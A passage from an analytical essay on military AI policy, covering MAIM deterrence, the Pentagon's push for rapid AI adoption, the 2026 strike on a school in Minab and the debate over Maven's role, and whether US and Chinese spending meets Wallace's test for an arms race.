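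*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doesn't count MAIM as a form of racing, because both sides end up slowing down. Its main objection is that MAIM relies on the threat of military escalation. If companies made their data centres very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A government would then have to choose between letting its rival finish and starting what might become a war.

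Sabotage is also harder to time than nuclear retaliation. Retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when much of the evidence is hidden in software. A state that can't tell whether its rival is holding back might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Letting rivals see into data centres would help, but they would have to agree on how. MAIM therefore needs a good deal of the cooperation that *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes it, expects to fail elsewhere. The paper dismisses a voluntary moratorium as toothless because nobody could verify it.

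MAIM would not restrain ordinary military AI, because no government is likely to bomb a data centre when a rival's drones get slightly better at recognising tanks. For systems like these, supporters of the competitive reading have to rely on developing them faster than rivals do.

### Whether the advantage would last

A lead in the models themselves may not last long. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* said that a three-month gap could "disappear quickly" if the other side was better at putting its models to use. This supports Hegseth's emphasis on adoption but also suggests that getting each new model within 30 days is worth little on its own.

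*The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, better explains how speed could produce a lasting lead. It suggests that the Pentagon's Pace-Setting Projects could solve problems such as access to data and security approvals, after which other parts of the military would copy the solutions. The Pentagon could then "out-cycle" China by learning faster and replacing what doesn't work. China might copy any one system and still be behind, because the Americans would already have moved on.

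Hegseth accepts that rivals can copy American inventions and AI models, but he thinks authoritarian states can't reproduce America's open research culture. He also counts on data from two decades of military operations. This data may give the United States an advantage over China, which is short of it, but it describes past wars and may be less useful in future ones.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon can adopt AI quickly. Its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, went from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million the following June, and a Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, according to The Decoder. These figures measure use and time saved on office work, not the quality of the plans or any military advantage over rivals.

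In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung give examples of military technology that performed worse than promised. American commanders expected electronic sensors to transform the war in Vietnam, but the Viet Cong found simple ways around them. In the 1991 Gulf War, contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors later found that destroying each target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions. The coalition still won easily, so the Gulf example is better evidence of exaggerated sales claims than of useless technology. Vietnam is the more serious problem for Hegseth because the enemy adapted. He would answer that American forces must push out updates faster than an enemy can adjust.

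Abou-Elias and Hartung also object that Hegseth measures success by how fast the military adopts AI rather than by how reliable it is. This is a little unfair, because he also asks for measures of "mission impact", though not for reports of how often systems fail. CNAS accepts the need for urgency but argues that the decisive advantage will go to whoever can field reliable systems. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at finding the wrong targets.

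The argument for speed also assumes that a rival won't speed up too. If both sides adopt AI twice as fast and test half as much, neither gains on the other, and both have less reliable weapons. Hegseth argues that America's rivals are already moving as fast as they can. In his speech, he said the United States was running "a peacetime science fair" while they ran "a wartime arms race". If he is right, American acceleration can't provoke much more effort from them. Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of PLA procurement requests, which covered AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, cyber defence and finding targets, according to The Decoder. These requests show that China is buying military AI, but not how fast it would move if the United States moved differently. Pentagon officials sped up after watching a parade in Beijing, and Chinese officers who read a public memorandum about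 "Military AI Dominance" could easily do the same.

Supporters of speed can fairly reply that nobody has shown that a rival slows down when one state holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual restraint is implausible because militaries want the capabilities that a pause would rule out. If the rival carries on, the state that paused has given up its position for nothing, which is the outcome Jervis thought states feared most. Nobody has shown that American speed deters China either, but a government that has to choose under this uncertainty may reasonably prefer not to fall behind.

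The reply is a good argument against a one-sided pause but a much weaker one against testing, which is beneficial whatever the rival does. The Commission could therefore ask for both speed and testing without assuming goodwill from China. To justify waiving tests, Hegseth would have to show that they take long enough for the United States to lose a useful lead, and he gives no figure for their length.

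## The case for looking at the people who deploy AI

The accountability objection is about the people who decide how to use AI. Kevin Baker and Rebecca Crootof developed two versions of it after American missiles destroyed a school in southern Iran on the first day of Operation Epic Fury. Evidence since the strike points to a series of human decisions, including one to trust software to catch mistakes, although many people had suspected that AI chose the school.

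### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, an Iranian city of about 80,000 people. The school had 403 pupils on two floors and stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. Two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed officials who worked on the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. *Do not forget Minab*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, reports at least three missiles. Early reports said two strikes came about 40 minutes apart, but witnesses who spoke to the investigative outlet Drop Site News remembered explosions in quick succession, according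 to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

The reported death toll has changed several times. Within days of the strike, Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quoted an Iranian ambassador who said that 150 students had died. Later in March, the chair of a UN fact-finding mission on Iran said more than 168 people had died, according to UN News (2026), while The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026), a digest of the American press, gave at least 175. Minab's prosecutor later listed 156 deaths. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a Paraguayan newspaper report from the city, breaks the same total down into 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.

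That figure is the best supported. Drop Site's reporters counted at least 156 dead after speaking to teachers, parents and first responders. The UN mission later counted at least 178 deaths in two American strikes that day, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Of those deaths, 22 were in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. But these counts may all come partly from Iranian officials. The Los Angeles Times reports a slightly higher number of children killed, at least 123.

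Some people doubted the early figures. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand said only sources tied to the regime had confirmed them, and asked what dozens of boys had been doing in a girls' school. The school taught both boys and girls. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so the many reports that most victims were girls also seem to be wrong.

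The school was on an American target list because a Pentagon database still described the site as a military facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied this data to Central Command. The grounds belonged to the naval base until 2015, according to The Week. Commercial satellite images show that the site had walls and separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings.

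Baker writes that nobody had updated the entry since at least 2013. The officials in the Los Angeles Times didn't say when the entry was last updated, only that the visible changes to the site went back almost a decade. If both accounts are right, the entry was accurate when someone wrote it and then stayed wrong for about ten years. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. American intelligence therefore already had the information that could have spared the school, and the same information was available on Google Maps.

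### What the inquiries have found

Within days, military investigators thought that American forces were probably responsible. By 11 March, newspapers were reporting a preliminary finding that Central Command had made a targeting mistake based on outdated data. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the destruction to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives. But Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The United States has still not formally accepted responsibility.

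The Pentagon had not released its report on the school strike in Iran by late November, although officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October Hegseth's advisers were planning to hold it until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of finishing it, but this would achieve little while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on.

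The public knows the findings only through anonymous officials, who described an accumulation of small failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left staff less time to finalise each one. The database entry was wrong. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which Hegseth had cut heavily, reviewed the site. Some staff at Central Command also relied too much on the AI in Maven. The officials' account is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it against the report, and it would suit anyone who might otherwise be held responsible for a large failure.

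The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion in September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Its experts thought that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the compound next door. They also held that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

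The mission also gave a different reason for the strike, saying that the United States relied on intelligence, which it had not properly verified, that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials in the Los Angeles Times described an outdated database entry and a decision to attack the Revolutionary Guard's navy, and did not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true. But an outdated entry can remain in a database because nobody looks at it, whereas a tip about a commander would mean that someone had considered this site shortly before the attack, and that person would have more to explain.

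Much of the legal question depends on what the attackers knew. Amnesty International said in March that if they failed to recognise the building as a school, that would indicate gross negligence and a serious violation of the laws of war. It said that if they knew a school stood beside the compound and attacked anyway, without giving a warning or waiting until night, they would have recklessly launched an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence already shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. None of these judgments depends on whether the attackers used AI.

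### How Maven moves a detection to a strike

Baker's *Kill Chain* (Artificial Bureaucracy, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System using Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and training material. He had no inside access, so his account is a better guide to how the software is meant to work than to how Central Command used it in February.

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher that no analyst has seen before. Maven combines the footage with satellite images, radar and other intelligence, which staff used to gather from eight or nine separate systems. Computer vision software, trained to recognise objects in images, finds the launcher and gives the identification a confidence score. An operator sees a point on a map and, with three clicks, turns it into a formal detection and sends it into the targeting process.

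The launcher then appears on a screen like a project-management board, where it moves from left to right through columns for the stages of the decision and for the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may use force. Maven ranks the available ways to attack the launcher, pairing aircraft or missiles with munitions, and an officer picks one. Depending on who is using the system, Maven then sends the plan either to another officer for approval or straight on to be carried out.

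Palantir added language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to Maven in late 2024, years after the main system was running, to summarise documents and answer questions. Baker is emphatic that no language model in Maven detects targets or matches weapons to them. A bad summary could still mislead an officer, but there is no public evidence that this happened at Minab.

The military uses a different process for buildings it already knows about. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the Minab compound was probably a "deliberate target", which planners select long in advance. Central Command has compiled its list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Human reviewers check each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If they notice something odd, they would normally ask for computer vision to compare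 old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The reviewers may have had no reason to, because a single recent image doesn't show what has changed.

The military wanted Maven largely for its speed. In 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven handled the same volume of targeting work as the about 2,000 people who did it for the whole 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour.

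The team would make a decision every 3.6 seconds. With 20 people, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target. In that time a reviewer could confirm that a package is complete, but could hardly find out whether the information in it is true.

Nobody has published evidence that any unit works at this rate, though. The entire force hit 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, and planners had chosen many of them beforehand. Baker suggests that nobody searched the internet for the school because nobody would at a thousand decisions an hour. This is a weak explanation of Minab, since the site had been on a list for years and reviewers should have had a day or more to look at it again. Speed probably mattered earlier, when the lists of proposed targets were being prepared.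 That work, which includes judging how well each target serves the operation's aims, used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of it to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

### What AI contributed at Minab

No evidence has emerged that Claude or any other AI system selected the school. The site came from a database that people were responsible for maintaining and may have neglected. In the first weeks, though, the public debate was mostly about whether Claude had chosen the target. The suspicion was natural, because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled in public and the press had reported that the military used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

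Albergotti's sources went further in March and blamed the analysts who had missed the changes in the satellite images. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than people. That was also speculation, and it assumes that someone would have asked the software the right question.

The officials who spoke in September said AI played a larger but indirect part. Staff fed the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into Maven, and it "ultimately emerged" among the recommended targets for the first day. That wording doesn't make clear whether the software or the staff gave the site priority. It is also unclear why some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in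 it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Palantir may be right about its contract, but two people familiar with those contracts said users of tools like Maven often come to expect things the terms don't cover. After the strike, the company added a function that checks a target's underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, which suggests that Maven had not done this before, at least not in that form. The function has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

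If the officials are right, the most likely explanation is that people put a false entry into the software and that some of them assumed the software would flag it. This resembles automation bias, except that they trusted the absence of a warning instead of a recommendation. On this account, AI did not choose the school, though it probably played some part in what happened.

### Baker's argument about "AI error"

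Baker wrote in March, before most of this was public. His subject is the way people talked about the strike, and his argument has roughly four steps:

1. A prominent technology draws attention, credit and blame to itself and away from the rest of the system it belongs to.
2. Calling a strike an "AI error" leaves out the people whose decisions led to it.
3. Technical questions about the AI then displace the questions of who authorised the war and whether the strike was lawful.
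4. The people who made those decisions gain "a place to hide".

The first step comes from *The Charisma Machine* (2019), Morgan Ames's study of technologies that have this effect, which she calls charisma. Charisma differs from hype because critics add to it as much as salespeople do. Someone who warns that Claude might hallucinate a target still keeps the conversation on Claude. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Maven. By 2026 the military was using Maven to plan a war, and Baker thought hardly anybody was arguing about it.

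Baker's second step is to examine the word "decision". In military usage, and increasingly in journalism, it can mean a target nomination that software has scored and forwarded. Baker wants to keep the older meaning, a choice by a person who could be held accountable for it. In that sense, people made many decisions before the strike. They chose to shorten the kill chain, to treat deliberation as delay, and to start the war, which Congress neither authorised nor stopped.

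The third step is the weakest because it depends on what the public and Congress would otherwise have discussed, and Baker supports it mainly with examples of press coverage. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about AI in the strikes, and their letter also asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a possible war crime. The fourth step also has a gap, because "AI error" can shield a person from blame only if someone in authority offers it as an excuse. The administration has publicly blamed Iran and cited an unfinished investigation.

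Baker also offers an explanation for the strike. Organisations run on written procedures, but they depend on people who notice when a rule or category no longer fits the case. Organisations can't easily admit this, because their authority rests on appearing to follow rules. People therefore exercise this judgment informally, in meetings and arguments that look like wasted time to anyone trying to speed up the process. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, admires bee swarms, which pass on information without reports or meetings. Baker thinks software built on this ideal keeps the rules but removes the occasions when someone might question them.

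He therefore holds a technology partly responsible. His own answer to what happened to the kill chain is Palantir. He complains that people examined the wrong software and asked whether it had malfunctioned, when Maven may have worked much as its buyers wanted.

### Targeting errors before AI

Baker's historical cases are the strongest part of his essay, because they show the same kind of failure happening without modern AI. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, General Wesley Clark demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA proposed only one target during the war, a Yugoslav government office for military supplies. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps. The bombs hit the Chinese embassy, which had recently moved to a site 440 metres from the intended building, and killed three Chinese journalists.

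The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database of facilities did not include the new address. Several reviews missed the mistake because each relied on the one before. Jon Lindsay, who served as a Navy intelligence officer in that war and later wrote *Information Technology and Military Power*, calls this circular reporting, in which many people seem to have checked a file but have all repeated the same error. On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters with doubts. He couldn't say exactly what was wrong when asked about the risk to civilians, and the attack went ahead.

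This case closely resembles Minab. In both, one part of the government knew the truth but the targeting database did not contain it, and leaders wanted many targets. A false entry and pressure to produce many targets are evidently enough to cause this kind of disaster.

But Belgrade also counts against Baker's own explanation. The 1999 process had the slow reviews and human conversations that he thinks Maven removed, and one person raised a doubt, but the strike still went ahead. Deliberation helps only if the people involved have independent information and the authority to stop an attack.

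Baker's other main case, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, suggests that they sometimes do. British and American officers took turns leading shifts in the coalition's air operations centre. Lt Col John Fyfe, who studied the targeting there, found that the Americans pressed ahead while the British reviewed the risks and benefits again before approving a strike. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. Fyfe credited the British officers with slowing a sometimes chaotic operation on numerous occasions when it was moving too fast. Baker concludes that officers caught mistakes because of the delay that later reformers tried to remove.

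This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of going slowly. The British also had tighter rules of engagement, which might have prevented the same mistakes at any speed. Baker also doesn't say how many strikes each side approved. A commander could reasonably reply that caution has risks too, since an enemy launcher could escape while officers reconsider.

The same war provides better evidence that speed can't replace good intelligence. Marc Garlasco, who led high-value targeting at the Pentagon, ran the fastest targeting cycle the United States had used yet. He recommended fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders. The bombs were accurate, but none killed its intended target.

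In Vietnam the US military couldn't tell how badly its electronic sensors were working. The Air Force claimed to have used them to destroy or damage 46,000 trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail. According to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. Nobody outside the programme had the standing to challenge its figures, much as nobody outside the Pentagon can now check the findings on Minab.

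### Crootof's version, and where the two part

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) agrees with Baker about who is to blame. She argues that the Pentagon used, and probably still uses, a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, and that this would be the problem with or without AI. American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. In both cases, she argues, operators read ambiguous information as confirmation of what they already believed. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

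Crootof nevertheless thinks that AI adds risks of its own. If the data is bad, software spreads the error faster and across more targets, and makes the result seem more authoritative. AI systems can also be fooled in ways that a human sentry would not be. A system trained to detect Marines failed to detect any of the eight who tested it, though some somersaulted past it, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. She also worries about moral offloading, in which an operator who has qualms about a strike feels better because a machine seems to have made the decision.

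She doesn't think keeping a human in the loop solves these problems. In 1988 the combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* labelled an Iranian airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the label, including the fact that an airliner is about twice the size of a fighter. They shot the airliner down and killed 290 people. This is a clearer example of automation bias than Minab, where, as far as anyone has reported, the staff had no contrary evidence.

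Baker and Crootof disagree about what to do with such facts. Crootof counts them as evidence against the Pentagon. She argues that an institution that buys a system with known weaknesses has a duty to design its procedures around them, so people have to study how the AI fails to know what its users should have done. She believes good design can deal with most of the problems. Baker fears that this kind of study treats an atrocity as an engineering failure that better software might have prevented, and lets the people responsible for the war drop out of the discussion. He also seems to doubt that a process built for speed can be made safe, since he thinks safety came from the slow parts.

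Crootof and Baker would probably judge Palantir's new checking function differently. On Crootof's view, it is the sort of safeguard a responsible military would have wanted before the war, provided someone tests it and staff know what it can miss. Baker's argument gives reason to worry that the function will make people even more willing to leave the checking to Maven. Who is right depends on whether officers examine a target more or less carefully after the software raises no objection.

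Crootof is more convincing on the technology. The officials described misplaced trust in Maven, a risk that she had identified in April and that people would miss if they strictly refused to discuss AI. Their account is also a more exact description of a human failure than "the Pentagon's process" is, because somebody was responsible for telling Central Command's staff what Maven did and didn't check. Baker is stronger on the questions that no study of targeting can answer, such as whether the war itself was lawful.

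Crootof also points out a gap in the law. Criminal liability for war crimes requires a wilful act. She thinks that standard is right, but it lets people accused of recklessness reply that accidents happen in war, and the victims of a real accident have no right to compensation. She wants a way to compensate them that doesn't depend on convicting anybody. The UN mission has since treated Minab as reckless rather than accidental, so it may not fall into that gap. Bereaved families are suing the United States for compensation in an Iranian court, which held the first hearing in late November, according to ABC Color.

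Neither version shows that competition between states is irrelevant. Baker himself traces Maven to the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon announced in 2014 to preserve its advantage over China and Russia. Robert Work described the strategy as a way to make decisions faster than those countries could. Rivalry helps explain why the United States wanted a system that condenses hours of work into minutes, but it doesn't explain why nobody corrected the entry for a school in Minab. The Pentagon could have done that at any time without falling behind its rivals.

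## Is there an AI arms race?

Hegseth says America's rivals are running an arms race, and the 2015 open letter warned that one was coming. Scharre says there isn't one. They partly disagree about the facts, but they also mean different things by the term. Wallace's definition is useful because it sets a criterion that two rivals might not meet.

### Wallace's test and the answer in 2021

Wallace wanted to separate arms races from the ordinary efforts of states to improve their forces. A state that buys new technology is not necessarily in an arms race, even if it buys the technology to keep up with a rival. Scharre sets out Wallace's conditions in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*:

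1. The military spending of two or more states grows abnormally fast at the same time.
2. The states have roughly comparable capabilities.
3. Their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
4. The growth comes from the rivalry and not from unrelated domestic forces.

Wallace quantified the first condition. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. The classic examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but unusually rapid growth in spending or forces is a common criterion.

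Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and policies, but that AI did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's budget for fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the total. Wallace's test is about growth rather than one year's share, but AI spending was too small to change the conclusion. Doubling it the next year would have raised the budget's growth by only 0.7 percentage points. Adding private investment would produce a much larger figure, but most of that money does not go into weapons.

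Heather Roff objected to the term "arms race", writing in *The Frame Problem* (2019) that it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre, who quotes her, points out that AI is not a weapon like a missile or a tank and, like Horowitz, compares it with electricity. This is right about AI in general but less persuasive about what armies build with it. Steel isn't a weapon either, but Britain and Germany raced to build battleships out of it. Wallace's test also doesn't depend on whether AI is a weapon, because it measures total military spending.

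Scharre gave the same answer when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him in October 2025. Again relying on Bloomberg's work, he estimated that AI makes up about 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget and said, "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." He prefers the term "adoption competition" because the US military is at least five years behind the best commercial AI, so a laboratory lead of six to 12 months over China is unimportant.

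### The American request for 2027

Scharre's figures are out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began in October. That is 42 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). At any plausible rate of inflation, the real increase would still be far above Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent.

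The request also included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), an office that develops and buys drones and the software that lets them work together. That was up from the $225.9 million it received in fiscal 2026, an increase of 24,070 per cent according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

The percentage is correct but misleading. The $225.9 million paid for one small office. An official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 figure is the first to combine nearly all the Pentagon's spending on uncrewed systems, including purchases, maintenance and training. Much of the apparent growth is therefore money that other parts of the Pentagon would previously have requested.

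A nearer comparison is the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, a figure reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Measured against that, the new money is a fourfold increase. But the categories still differ. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down $53.6 billion of the request:

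- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
- $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", which means supplying forces under attack
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", which lets machines work together
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

In fiscal 2026 the Pentagon had listed defences against drones separately, at $3.1 billion. Counting only the uncrewed systems and the collaborative autonomy gives a much smaller increase:

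| Comparison | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG alone | $0.23 billion | $54.6 billion | 242 to 1 |
| Autonomous systems in 2026, the whole $53.6 billion in 2027 | $13.4 billion | $53.6 billion | 4 to 1 |
| Autonomous systems in 2026, uncrewed systems and collaborative autonomy in 2027 | $13.4 billion | $21.4 billion | 1.6 to 1 |

The last ratio may be a little low, because the 2026 figure may have included collaborative combat aircraft, the drones that fly beside crewed fighters. For 2027, the Pentagon put them in a separate $21 billion category. The Pentagon would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion, though it could choose to do so in two. Spread evenly over five years, that is less than $11 billion a year. But officials plan to spend more of it early on, and the military doesn't spend all of an ordinary budget in one year either.

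A drone budget is also a poor measure of AI spending because, as Scharre told Rodriguez, human pilots still steer most of the drones in Ukraine. But the Pentagon asked for a further $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Together, drones and AI infrastructure come to about $100 billion, or between 6 and 7 per cent of the request. That is a much larger share than Bloomberg found for 2020, even allowing for the broader categories, and AI is now clearly a priority.

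But $100 billion is less than a quarter of the proposed increase of about $440 billion. Most of the rest is for things like munitions, missile defence and factories. If the whole increase arrived, it would show that the United States was arming at an abnormal rate, with AI as one part of the build-up.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress has not approved any of this money. By 30 November it had passed none of its 12 annual spending bills, and a temporary measure was funding the government until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*.

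The Pentagon asked for $1.15 trillion through the normal budget and the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by a simple majority. It put 98 per cent of DAWG's money in the reconciliation request, leaving $1 billion in the normal budget. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said reconciliation gave officials more flexibility over when to commit the money and suited fast-changing technology.

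It was also a gamble. The Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control of both chambers in January. In November John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes to pass the $350 billion before then, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Trump has since insisted that the $1.5 trillion "cannot be cut!", but reconciliation no longer appears viable, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*.

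The ordinary spending bills contain much less for drones. The House Appropriations Committee approved the $1 billion for DAWG and called the plan to rely on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" (MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). A Senate committee's bill contains an additional $3 billion for the group, part of $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

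The total could also end up far below the request. Chris Coons, who is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee on defence spending, expects it to be "closer to a trillion than $1.5 [trillion]", according to Defense Daily's *Coons*. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) reports that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee has talked of capping it at $1 trillion.

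The 42 per cent increase implies that the previous year's budget was about $1.06 trillion. If Congress approved only the $1.15 trillion, spending would grow by about 9 per cent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. If it capped spending at $1 trillion, the budget would shrink by about 5 per cent. These percentages are rough because the totals may not cover exactly the same programmes, but a budget negotiation could keep American spending growth below the threshold for an arms race.

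Even the full $1.5 trillion might be a single surge in spending. Hegseth has described the money for autonomous systems as a one-time investment. Wallace describes arms races as spirals in which each side's spending provokes more from the other, so one large budget is not enough to show an arms race. Money can also take a long time to have any effect. Congress approved about $150 billion for defence through reconciliation for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon had committed only half of it almost a year later, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

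### China's spending

Wallace's test also requires the rival's spending to surge at the same time, and China's apparently hasn't. Its announced defence budget grew by roughly 7 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race.

In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon estimated that actual spending was 40 to 90 per cent higher than the announced budget. But this uncertainty is mostly about the size of the budget, and Wallace's test depends on its growth. If China leaves out the same proportion every year, its true spending also grows by about 7 per cent. Growth would exceed 10 per cent only if the undisclosed part were growing considerably faster than the rest, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

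China's spending on military AI is even harder to estimate. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by researchers at Georgetown University, uses published procurement contracts to estimate it at more than $1.6 billion a year. That estimate leaves out secret programmes, and it covers purchases, whereas Bloomberg's $5 billion for the United States covers research and development. The two figures suggest that neither military was spending much on AI around 2020, but they can't show which was spending more or how fast China's spending has grown since.

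### Rivalry, war and domestic politics

Wallace's remaining condition concerns the cause of the growth, and rivalry with China is certainly one cause. The Senate committee named China first among the adversaries its bill is meant to deter, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Recent wars seem to explain more of the request for drones. Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney, a senior Pentagon planner, cited Ukraine's ability to fight drone against drone cheaply and in large numbers when he explained the need to DefenseScoop. Benjamin Jensen, an expert on future war, told Task & Purpose that Iran had used $100,000 drones to destroy radars worth millions. A military that copies what works in other people's wars is modernising, which Wallace distinguished from racing. Iran is also not a comparable rival of the United States, so money to replace munitions that American forces have fired at it is hard to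 count as part of an arms race with China.

Domestic politics affects the size of the defence budget. Some Republicans wanted to pass the $350 billion before January because they expected Democrats, who oppose the war with Iran, to withhold the money. The Pentagon also wants $113.1 billion of the reconciliation money to expand and modernise the American defence industry, which gives companies and the members of Congress who represent their workers a reason to support the spending. Leading figures in both parties accept a budget of around $1 trillion, and rivalry with China is probably part of the reason. The difference between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion depends much more on the war and on who won the midterms than on that rivalry.

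Companies that sell AI also lobby for it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the AI industry influences American decision-makers in ways that go beyond the limits the country usually places on its scientific advisers. It is hard to tell how much of the growth lobbying explains, because companies would lobby for the money whether or not the rivalry was real. Lobbying might also succeed partly because of the rivalry, since a company selling drones has a better argument when officials are worried about China. Wallace's condition excludes only domestic forces that are independent of the rivalry, and in practice it is hard to separate domestic forces from the rivalry.

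The United States and China therefore still don't meet Wallace's test for an arms race. China's known military spending is growing too slowly, Congress hasn't approved the surge in US spending, and much of that surge has causes other than competition with China. But the two countries are closer to meeting the test than they were in 2021, and they could meet it if Congress approved the full $1.5 trillion and China responded.

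### Whether spending is the right measure

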